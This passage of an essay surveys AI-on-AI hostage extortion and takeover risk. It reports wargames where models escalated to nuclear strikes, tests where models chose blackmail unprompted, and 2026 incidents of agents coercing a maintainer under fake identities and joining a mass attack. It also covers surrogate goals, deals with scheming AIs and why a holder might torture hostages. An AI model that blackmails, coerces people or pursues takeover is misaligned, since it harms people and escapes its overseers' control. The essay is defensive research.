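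Deadlines mattered even more than the models' characters. In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it won 75%, mostly by escalating sharply when it was about to lose. In one of these, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional weapons because it had long failed to follow through on its signals. GPT-5.2 hit Gemini with a nuclear strike that same turn.

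Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the different scenarios they appeared in, and 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence. Still, the results should make a government cautious about judging an AI's threats by its past restraint. An AI that has never hurt anybody may behave differently shortly before it is switched off. Kyle's five o'clock deadline may have had a similar effect.

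Games between two copies of the same model also varied widely from model to model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear weapons by turn four, and one had won by turn seven. Being the same model does not seem to be enough to keep two AIs at peace, at least when they are cast as enemies.

### Payers, refusers and pointless threats

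In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to test a defence against threats, but they first had to find out how models respond without it. They wrote 101 short scenarios in which someone threatens the person or business that the model is deciding for, and the model has to give in or refuse. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours about him unless he buys a listing in its directory.

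In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues do not say whether this is a reasonable strategy, but they needed more varied answers, so they rewrote the instructions. Their later figures therefore don't measure how often a model would give in without the rewritten instructions.

Strangely, even strong models in the early trials often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. A pointless threat is a threat to do something the target has no reason to mind, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from their training text. If somebody in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the other person usually has a reason to hate that.

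Anyone who noticed this weakness in a target could extort it, even without hostages. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models of about that age, so newer ones may well do better. The reviewers in the experiment by Smith and colleagues mostly judged threats to be irrelevant, so if they made an error, it was the opposite one.

Neither pattern looks like the reasoning that functional decision theory recommends, in which refusing makes sense only if it discourages threats. To find out whether models can reason this way, researchers give them puzzles with the same structure. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions of this type, mainly to measure how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer.

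One question concerns two exact copies of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A copy that cooperates can expect its twin to cooperate too, and similar reasoning supports refusing a predictor's blackmail. In another question, a predictor decides what to put in a transparent box by guessing what Alice will do when she sees it, and she must decide whether to buy a sleep mask before walking in. If seeing the money would tempt her into the choice that the predictor punishes, she might do better not to see it. A government might likewise do better if it could not watch the holder's broadcasts from the region.

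A model that answers such questions well might still give in to a threat. Someone answering a puzzle has nothing to lose, and knowing that a policy of refusal is wise is different from keeping to it while people are dying. A useful experiment would test the same models with both puzzles and threats, to see whether those that favour refusal in the puzzles also refuse when threatened.

### Incidents in 2026

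Two reports from August 2026 describe what AI agents actually did without being cast as villains in a story. The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, someone who looks after a shared piece of code. This was mild coercion of a human and involved no hostages, but the incident makes it easier to believe the part of Shulman's scenario in which an AI deals with people while pretending to be a group of humans.

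The other report, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated in an attack. One AI can only use hostages against another if the two are on different sides, but agents that readily join forces might end up on the same side, against people. The hostages would then be leverage only against human governments.

I don't think the incident shows that rival AIs would cooperate. The agents came from one developer, and such agents can cooperate much more easily than AIs built by competitors with different goals. The incident also gives no evidence that any of the agents would protect people from the others. If anything, it counts against the idea that there will reliably be an aligned AI to threaten, because an agent that joins hundreds of others in an attack isn't protecting people.

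### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to test the central case, in which an AI chooses to threaten people's lives to pressure another AI that cares about them. The models in Anthropic's tests chose blackmail without being told to, but they threatened a human rather than another AI. Smith and colleagues had one AI threaten another with harm to a third person, but the first AI was following instructions and the second had no particular duty to that person. Payne's players could threaten whole populations, but no player lost points when people died.

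A proper test would need a target AI whose task is to keep certain people safe and which also has something else to protect, so that giving in to a threat means a real loss. The other AI would need a goal that the target's resources would help with, and several ways to pursue it, including trade, theft and doing without those resources. It should not be told to make threats, and researchers would first measure how often it makes them anyway.

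The researchers would then have to measure how often the holder hurts the people when the target refuses (p in the game-theory section), and how often it hurts them anyway or makes a second demand when the target gives in (q). None of the experiments above measures q. In the study by Smith and colleagues, the run stopped as soon as the reviewer approved, so nobody knows whether the attackers would have left Dr Ellison alone.

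It would also be worth telling some holders beforehand that the target never gives in. If those holders make fewer threats than the others, that would be the first direct evidence that refusal deters an AI. If they make just as many, the case for refusing gets much weaker. Another version could let the target's human principals overrule it. A third could give the holder a real use for the land, which would show whether models can tell extortion from a sale.

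The hardest part of such an experiment would be making the scenario believable. A model could easily tell that a simulated region of ten million people under armed drones is a test, and models seem to behave differently when they recognise one. A smaller scenario might work better, such as two AI systems that share control of a hospital's power supply and disagree about who should get the spare computing time.

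## Proposed defences against hostage threats

An aligned AI that always refuses ransoms may meet fewer hostage-takers, but it cannot help the hostages of one that carries out its threat anyway. One proposed defence for such cases is for the AI's designers to give it a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about as much as human lives, in the hope that hostage-takers would threaten that instead. If the talks then failed, nobody would get hurt.

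*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) illustrates surrogate goals with an example. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her own values so that she also hates anyone making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, because she would find the sphere horrendous, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, she survives. People probably can't change their values like this, so Baumann thinks the method is more realistic for advanced AI systems.

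### A surrogate goal in the hostage example

Oesterheld and colleagues use a surrogate threat in which the threatener burns its own money, so the amount can match what it would have lost by carrying out the original threat. In the hostage example, the equivalent is for the holder to destroy its own chips. The holder would lose 5 points by killing the ten million, the same as by destroying about one in thirteen of its chips. The designers therefore make the aligned AI count that destruction as a loss of 100 points, the same as the deaths.

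Suppose the aligned AI gives in with probability 0.5, whichever threat it faces. As before, the holder carries out its threat with probability 0.8 if refused and 0.3 if paid. The ransom is a loss of 20 points, and later demands are a loss of 10. The table shows the average loss for the people behind the AI.

| | Holder threatens the hostages | Holder threatens its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pays | 60 | 30 |
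| The AI refuses | 80 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 70 | 15 |

The 55-point difference comes entirely from lives saved. The holder collects just as many ransoms and loses the same 5 points whenever it carries out a threat. It also saves the point it would have spent on keeping hostages, so it should slightly prefer the new threat. That saving makes extortion a little more attractive, since the chance of payment needed to make it worthwhile falls from about 21% to 17%. The designers could cancel this out by having the AI take the threat seriously only after the holder has wasted computing power worth one point.

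Baumann notes that the surrogate goal does nothing about the ransoms, and that other defences would have to deal with the resources lost to extortion and the power the extorter gains from them.

### What has to be true for it to work

The holder has to know about the surrogate goal and believe that the AI has it. This is difficult because observers learn what an agent cares about mostly by watching what it does. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an AI that protects people every day gives plenty of evidence that it values their lives, while an AI that never devotes resources to its surrogate goal gives no such evidence for that goal. Devoting resources to the goal would make it more believable but would waste those resources. The holder might instead inspect the AI or run a copy of it. Baumann also suggests building the goal in from the start, because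 an agent that has already adopted one has a reason to keep it secret.

The goal must also not interfere with the AI's other goals. An AI that hated the destruction of the hostage holder's chips in all circumstances could never bomb the holder's data centres. Baumann proposes a goal that takes effect only when somebody makes a threat, so the AI would mind the chips' destruction only if the holder destroyed them to punish a refusal. The AI would then need to tell threats from offers of trade, which is difficult.

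Baumann's third requirement is that the new goal leave threats about as attractive as they were. If the AI conceded less to surrogate threats than to real ones, holders would have a reason to go back to threatening people, or to punish anyone who adopted such a goal. If it conceded more, it would attract extorters. A holder might also make both kinds of threat at once to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate that can grow, such as a sphere that Alice hates more the larger it is, so that a holder who wants a bigger threat can make a bigger sphere.

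This requirement is hard to meet if the designers don't know how much the holder would lose by carrying out its threats. Suppose the holder has secret safe copies of itself, so it would lose only 2 points by killing the hostages. It would then rather threaten the hostages than its own chips. The designers could set the surrogate at 2 points to be safe, but the holder would then need only a 7% chance of payment to make a threat worthwhile. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem quantitatively, assuming that only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat. If the holder ignores the surrogate goal, the AI still cares about people as much as it did before, so the attempt has probably done no harm.

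### Would a holder switch once it has hostages?

An AI that has not yet seized anyone has a good reason to threaten its own chips instead of people, since it then doesn't need to occupy a region. An AI that already controls the region would save only the effort of continuing to hold it. Surrogate goals would therefore probably do more to prevent seizures than to free people already held.

The hostages may also have uses that the chips lack. If they protect the holder's data centres from bombing, a threat against the chips is a poor substitute, because the attacker already plans to destroy the chips. The platinum sphere would be a better substitute, but a general probably would not call off an air strike to prevent one.

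Other people care about the hostages too. Baumann considers a family whose members each adopt a different surrogate goal. A threat to Alice's life would still frighten the whole family, while a threat to make the sphere in her surrogate goal would frighten only her. In the example, the hostages have families and perhaps a government of their own. The holder would lose its leverage over them by threatening the surrogate instead, unless everyone who cared about the region had adopted a matching surrogate goal. Baumann calls getting everyone to do so a difficult coordination problem.

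The aligned AI also answers to human principals, who would have to let it hand over a tenth of its computing power to stop an enemy from wrecking the enemy's own chips. They would be strongly tempted to overrule it, and the enemy would know that. They might well order the AI to give in to save ten million lives, so the enemy would do better to keep threatening the lives. This may be the most serious practical obstacle, unless the principals can bind themselves to leave such decisions to the AI.

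### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave everyone at least as well off however they would have bargained otherwise. This guarantee is useful because it may be impossible to predict how the parties would bargain. Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, which is hard to predict.

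Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how Chicken can be made safer without anyone guessing. Each player writes down a move, having committed in advance to act on the result in a particular way.

| Moves | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs in the safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
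| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so those who would have dared in the old game should dare in the new one. The players get the better payoffs partly by agreeing to use a move that neither would make alone, conceding outright. It gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, and the first then passes 3 back. When both dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash. They cannot remove the crash entirely, because both would then always dare.

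The method requires both sides to be able to make binding promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such improvements are far more common in randomly generated games if the players can also pay each other. If the players can sell an outside party a stake in the result, improvements exist in almost any game where one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. A hostage crisis is such a game, since killing the hostages hurts both sides. Finding an improvement may still be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), shows that for some kinds of commitment, even deciding whether an improvement exists is computationally difficult.

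*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies a different form called renegotiation. Each side hands its decisions to a program that others can read. The program bargains exactly as its owner would have. If bargaining fails and the other side has a similar program, both programs propose a less destructive outcome and accept it if their proposals match. In the hostage example, the holder might still demand a tenth of the computing power and the aligned AI might still refuse, but the two programs would then settle on leaving the region alone.

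Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the main result and its gaps in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Under certain assumptions, every party individually prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others asked for. These include that the parties choose their programs at the same moment and that each can verify how the other's program would have behaved in different circumstances. A hostage-taker that has moved first and hides its code would meet neither assumption. DiGiovanni also thinks one of the published algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

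### Why people might bargain harder

All of these schemes work only if the parties bargain as if failure were still terrible. Vojta Kovarik and others object that people who know failure has become harmless will stop bargaining this way. They might build their next AI to be tougher, or gradually come to favour tough AIs without meaning to.

In the hostage example, the people behind the aligned AI lose nothing when it refuses a surrogate threat, so they would like it to refuse every time. Suppose they quietly cut the chance that it gives in to these threats from 50% to 10%. The holder would then expect to gain 2 points and lose 3.6 by threatening the AI's chips, so it would stop. If the AI still gave in half the time when lives were at stake, the holder would go back to threatening lives.

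DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He proposes two tests. Under the first, a party must ask for the same amount whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. The second, stricter test requires it to ask for what it would have asked for had it known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An AI that demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded only 50% without the scheme, could pass the first test and fail the second. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter test is necessary.

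The order in which an AI acquires its surrogate goal and its bargaining policy may matter a great deal. An AI that already has the goal minds the surrogate loss when it decides how tough to be, whereas developers who fix the toughness beforehand have nothing at stake. This is an argument for giving the AI the surrogate goal early in training, though doing so does not help with principals who can change the AI's instructions later.

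### Surrogate goals in language models

The last section described early trials on pointless threats from a study by Oesterheld and colleagues. In the same study, they tried giving language models surrogate goals. They wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to the ordinary threat in the same story. They tried four methods. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt that explained the idea, and the second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The other two used a three-step procedure. The model first checks whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as the ordinary one it stands for, and a fresh session of the model then answers the rewritten message. The fourth method also trained the model on the rewriting step.

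Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure came close to the intended behaviour, and the simple instruction did much worse. The three-step procedure also had the smallest side effects. In 1,216 test situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. With the simple instruction, Claude 3 Opus also scored much lower on ordinary tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so with that model the three-step procedure produced valid answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

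The three-step procedure partly answers the objection about bargaining harder. The session that decides whether to pay never learns that the threat was harmless, so it has no reason to bargain harder. But its owners do know, and they could rewrite its instructions.

The scheme requires a model that treats the two threats alike, but nobody has shown that an extorter would then switch to the surrogate threat. The study could not test this, because no threatener in it chose what to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat. The models in the study could also only give in or refuse. A real target could send for help or make a counteroffer, and the matching response to a surrogate threat is much less clear in those cases.

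### Making people harder to harm

Unlike the defences above, protecting people doesn't need any cooperation from the holder. If half of the ten million could get out of the region or into shelters before the holder made its demand, the aligned AI would stand to lose 50 points instead of 100. Meeting the demand would then reduce the expected loss from deaths by 25 points but give up 30, so the AI should refuse, whereas before it should have agreed. The holder could respond by taking more hostages, but that would require time and drones.

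Different weapons call for different protection. Useful measures against a pathogen work before anyone has identified it, such as stockpiled respirators, filtered air in public buildings and routine wastewater testing. These could help during the delay that Bengio and colleagues worry about, since a mask works months before a vaccine arrives. Spreading people out protects well against drones but poorly against a contagious disease, unless some groups are truly isolated. Hackers can threaten much less harm if staff can run hospitals and water plants by hand. Better security at the data centres where AIs run would help even earlier, because an AI that cannot copy itself elsewhere would find it harder to take hostages.

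A government that could protect only some people would probably protect its leaders first. This would stop the hostage holder from frightening them into giving in, but it might also make them careless about everyone else.

The target can also build up resources that are useless to an extorter, such as knowledge, instead of flexible ones such as money, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests. For an aligned AI, this might mean using chips that stop working when they leave its control. The hostage holder would gain less from a ransom, but the AI would have less to trade with in a genuine sale.

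### Coalitions against extortion

A group of governments and AIs could agree not to give in to extortion and to punish anyone who tries it. In the worked example, a penalty of 19 points for taking hostages would leave the hostage-taker with nothing to gain from the threat, even if the target were certain to give in.

Because bombing the holder might get the hostages killed, members could instead penalise it by cutting off its electricity, chips or trade. This would work only while the holder depended on them, so the coalition's power would fade as AIs became more self-sufficient.

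Baumann describes anti-extortion work as a public goods problem, in which everyone benefits and each would like the others to contribute. Suppose a group has five members, each equally likely to be the next victim of a threat that would make it lose 60 points. Preventing that threat is worth 12 points to each member. If each has to give up 4 points to prevent it, each gains by joining. But if four members are enough to deter the hostage holder, the fifth does better by staying out. Parties that expect to receive threats have the most reason to contribute. An AI that is sure it will only make threats has no reason to, though one that is unsure which side it will be on might join even if it is misaligned.

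Human coalitions that agree to refuse hostage demands have a poor record, as the G8's broken promise on ransoms shows. A stronger agreement would have to penalise members that give in as well as hostage-holders that make threats, and support for it would be weakest during a crisis, when one member's citizens were the hostages. The members would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as extortion, or they might punish a country for making a deal to protect a region that an AI wanted to clear for reasons other than extortion.

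### Deals with misaligned AIs

An AI may take hostages because it has no better way to get anything it wants. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering to pay misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over, which it defines roughly as having less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI has poor alternatives to a deal because it also expects newer models to replace it, and those models may not share its goals.

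In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI cannot sign a contract. Most of the money would stay invested until there were better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. The AI could spend the money on anything harmless, such as a charity it favoured or computing time.

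Offering an AI a reward for cooperating can benefit both sides. If control of the future is worth 100 points to the AI and it has a 1% chance of getting it, cooperating means giving up about one point in expectation. An offer of 2 points would be attractive even if the AI saw only a 70% chance that it would be honoured. Redwood Research admits that stronger AIs that care about the quantity of resources would probably ignore such offers, so by the time an AI can threaten ten million people, it may be too late to secure its help with a small offer.

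An earlier deal might still restrain the AI. Suppose the foundation holds money worth 15 points to the AI, which the AI forfeits if it takes hostages. A threat would then be worthwhile only if the chance of payment were at least about 83%, up from 21%. The AI could respond by adding the foundation's money to its demands, so the trustees would have to be out of its reach or unable to release the money early.

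### Reward or ransom?

Deals with AIs could teach them that they will be rewarded for causing trouble. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of a developer who offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed. An AI could take this as a reason to scheme undetected, keep the evidence and sell it.

Redwood Research tries to avoid this by paying for help that people can check, by paying only if the AI really is a schemer that is able to help, and by letting later investigators judge whether it complied. The distinction between buying help and paying a ransom is not entirely clear, because Redwood's list of things to buy includes not sabotaging the company and not trying to take it over, and kidnappers also demand payment for not doing harm.

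The baseline helps to distinguish a trade from extortion. Paying an AI to stop sabotaging research is a trade if it was already doing so for reasons of its own, but extortion if it started because it heard that companies pay. A company may not be able to tell which it is facing, but it can choose how to set the price. A price based on what the AI gives up, as in the two-point offer above, gives it little reason to invent dangers, while a price based on what people stand to lose rewards it for endangering more people. It also makes sense to offer deals before any threat and to withdraw the offer after one. That last rule is inferred from the argument about extortion and does not appear in Redwood Research's proposal.

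The AI has to believe the offer, but developers routinely lie to AIs in tests. Transformer reports a proposal that companies credibly mark their genuine offers as honest and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. The early evidence on paying models is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted more than 75% of the time, and they paid. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take the objection to Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic.

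### What could start now

| Defence | What it changes in a hostage situation | What could start now |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements | What the target cares about, or what happens when talks fail | Experiments in which an extorter can choose its threat |
| Protecting people | Whether the holder can harm them | Most of it, including respirators, manual controls and data-centre security |
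| Hard-to-use resources | Whether the target has something the holder wants | Chips that only their owner can run |
| Coalitions | What the holder loses by making a threat | Agreements between governments on penalties |
| Deals | What the AI has to lose before it takes hostages | Honesty rules, small paid experiments and a foundation |

Protecting people has the strongest case for early funding, because the same protections work against human terrorists and natural epidemics and don't depend on any theory of how AIs bargain. Deals with AIs come next, because they are most useful with AIs too weak to take over, and companies may not have such AIs for long. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that developers could start by not training their models to refuse deals from trusted people.

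Surrogate goals are further from use, but careless restrictions could rule them out early. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed the people who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for that case, but it would be risky because a misaligned AI could claim that its new values were a surrogate goal and that it had been unable to reach anyone.

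## Expert estimates: would hostage value keep people alive?

Without any of these defences, the ten million people in the example may live only as long as the holder has a use for them. Nobody seems to have estimated how many lives would be saved by people's value as hostages. But Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have both estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over, and their reasons suggest what part hostages would play.

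In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that if AIs took over, about half of the people now living would die, and that there is about a 25% chance of extinction. The first figure is an average over possible outcomes, from almost no deaths to the death of everyone. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour.

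### How Greenblatt reaches a half

Greenblatt adds up three causes of death.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
| AIs that actively want to harm people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| All three together | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

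The first row depends on how likely the AIs are to have some small reason to spare people. They might care slightly about people, or somebody else might offer them something in return. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a motive at 85%. A small motive could be enough because keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month. But he sees about a 20% chance that something would stop a small motive from working, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have such a motive and it is enough (0.85 × 0.8).

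He then adjusts for AIs that care much more than slightly, which he thinks is 30% likely, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

A small motive to keep people alive might fail because the AI is too impatient to accept even a short delay, or because it never gets round to such a minor priority. It might also fail because several AIs are in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, so any AI that stopped to protect people would lose a substantial share of the resources. The race matters most for hostages, since it arises only when AIs have rivals.

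Hostage value belongs mainly in the second row. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. Many rogue AIs would make mass death more likely, because one of them might gain from a pandemic. But an AI might keep people alive for a while to retain human allies. A holder that needs hostages also has a temporary reason to keep people alive.

Threats appear only in the third row. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might harm people to carry out its own threat, or one made by another system that pays it to do so. He expects the result to be worse than death. He seems to regard threats as rare, since they are only one possible reason in a category that he already considers unlikely.

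Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. A commenter put the chance that AIs would have even a small reason to spare people at no more than 10–15%. If that chance is 12% rather than Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient falls from about 70% to about 10%, which removes most of his reason for expecting survivors.

### Christiano and Soares on conflict

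Christiano gave his estimate in a 2023 comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares had argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them all, because it could use the energy in living things and in the sun. He added that people left alive might build a second superintelligence, and that taking them apart would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it.

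Christiano thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the probability closer to 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a faint preference for sparing them could be enough to keep them alive. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on many goals, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

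He thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If one AI gets ahead by a couple of days, the world as a whole gains almost nothing, but that AI may end up with a much larger share. He also thought that weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats they had made to force humans to back down. He did not give a separate probability for this kind of hostage-taking.

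Soares replied that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI can do so quickly, any conflict will be short.

Both men said they hadn't thought much about how many people would die. Another commenter on the same post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then a third, and in a later edit perhaps 20%. These numbers are all personal judgements, and a good argument or a different mood could change them a lot.

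### What this implies for hostages

Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano applies his estimate to a hostage crisis, so the rest of this part is inference from what they wrote.

If hostage value halved the deaths in the takeover itself, Greenblatt's average would fall from about 50% to about 41%. The gain is fairly small because people who survive the takeover must still survive the industrial expansion, and by then the AIs hold all the power and have nobody on Earth left to extort. Hostage value could also increase deaths, since an AI that makes threats will sometimes carry them out.

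Conflict gives hostages their value, but it also makes keeping them a greater disadvantage. Suppose the holder's industry doubles every ten days, and building around the region would set it back by two days. Its capacity would then always be about 13% lower than if it had cleared the land. The ransom is a tenth of the aligned AI's computing power, which equals 30% of the holder's because the aligned AI has three times as much. If the holder cares only about its own capacity, and computing power is a fair measure of that capacity, it should spare the region only if it sees at least an even chance of receiving the ransom. If sparing the region delayed it by a week, it would do better to clear the land at once, even if it were certain to receive the ransom.

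When industry grows more slowly, a delay caused by keeping hostages sets the holder back less. If industry doubled once a year, a week's delay would leave the holder with only about 1% less capacity.

How long hostages stay valuable depends heavily on whether Soares or Christiano is right about the length of conflicts. If Soares is right, one AI may win within days or weeks. If the AI holding the hostages won, it would have no more use for them, and their lives would depend on the small motives in Greenblatt's first row. If the aligned AI won, it could free them, unless the holder had killed them while losing.

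A settlement between the AIs would also end the hostages' value. One commenter on Soares's post argued that several AIs could agree to split the universe between them and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared them to colonial powers, which constantly fought one another and still conquered everyone else. An aligned AI that is party to the settlement will presumably ask for the hostages as part of its share, but two AIs that are indifferent to people will not.

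The hostages also lose their value as leverage if the holder learns that the target never gives in. A holder that took them only for a ransom may then let them go, but one that is in an industrial race and wants their land no longer has a reason to leave them alone.

Even while the conflict lasts, the holder may not need all of its hostages. In the game-theory section's first example, the target should pay whenever it values the hostages' lives at more than 60 points. If the target values every life equally, six million hostages are enough, and the holder could let the other four million die without reducing its ransom. A target that mainly feared extinction might pay just as much for a few thousand people.

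Survivors might not live in a way they would have chosen. Greenblatt says an AI with only a small motive to keep people alive could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. He counts uploading people against their will as killing them. An AI holding hostages might not agree, and if its target would make concessions to protect copies, it has no reason to keep the originals.

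### When survival may be worse than death

Some writers would not consider it good news if hostage value kept people alive. They work on s-risks, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes as risks of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that several s-risks in which agents deliberately cause suffering are among the largest in expectation, meaning their size multiplied by their probability.

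An AI that cared nothing for people would probably just kill them, because it would have no obvious reason to make them suffer unless it was in a conflict. Baumann (2018) suggests in *A typology of s-risks* that agents in an escalating war might threaten to bring about the worst outcomes they can, to force the other side to yield. DiGiovanni similarly says that AIs that fail to reach a compromise may do terrible things as a tactic, even if none of them wants to cause harm. Afterwards they would all wish they had made a deal, as human enemies often do after a war.

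*Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extorters have reason to pick the most vulnerable target. An AI that cares deeply about every person is an obvious choice, and one that also cares about animals gives extorters even more to threaten. Baumann expects that threats against an AI that has learned human preferences might violate those preferences in whatever way is most effective. His example is killing people, but killing would not be the most effective violation for many targets.

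The game-theory model shows why a holder might turn to cruelty. A target that put the chance of harm after compliance at 0.6 refused the holder's demand, because complying would have reduced its expected loss of life by only 20 points, less than the 30 it would lose by giving up computing power and facing later demands. Without capturing anyone else, the holder could threaten its hostages with years of torment instead. If the target counted that as a loss of 300, complying would reduce its expected loss by 60 points, so it should comply. A holder that wants to prove it is serious also has a reason to hurt hostages rather than kill them, because it can't use dead hostages for further threats.

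Greenblatt's estimates count deaths, so they would largely miss this kind of harm. A person whom an AI kept alive in misery for leverage would probably count as a survivor. Greenblatt says in a footnote that outcomes as bad as death or worse are possible for people who don't die.

Even appalling harm to billions of human hostages would fall far short of an s-risk by Baumann's standard, which requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than all that exists today. Even factory farming does not qualify. To reach that scale, the hostage-taker would have to create enormous numbers of new victims, most plausibly digital minds, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer.

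These writers don't claim that such outcomes are likely. DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, partly because there is no direct evidence for them and most intelligent agents would rather pursue other goals. Baumann describes his scenarios as informed guesses and warns that a vivid example can seem more representative than it is. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as an open question how much of the harm from threats would come from threats against humans rather than AIs.

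The same piece suggests that AIs able to predict each other perfectly might never carry out threats, because a holder would threaten only a target that was going to give in. A reader replied that real AIs may be too complicated to predict reliably, and that a holder could choose not to look at the target's code. Holders would therefore carry out threats when they guessed wrong or chose not to find out how the target would respond. Either could happen early on, when AIs have little experience of one another.

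Whether extinction would be better than a long captivity is partly a moral question. For people who put preventing intense suffering above everything else, an AI that keeps hostages may be worse than one that kills everybody quickly. Others would accept a good deal of suffering for the chance that somebody eventually frees the hostages. That chance depends on the conflict ending in the hostages' favour. A stalemate between evenly matched AIs might keep the hostages alive longest, but it would also give their captor the most time and reason to hurt them.
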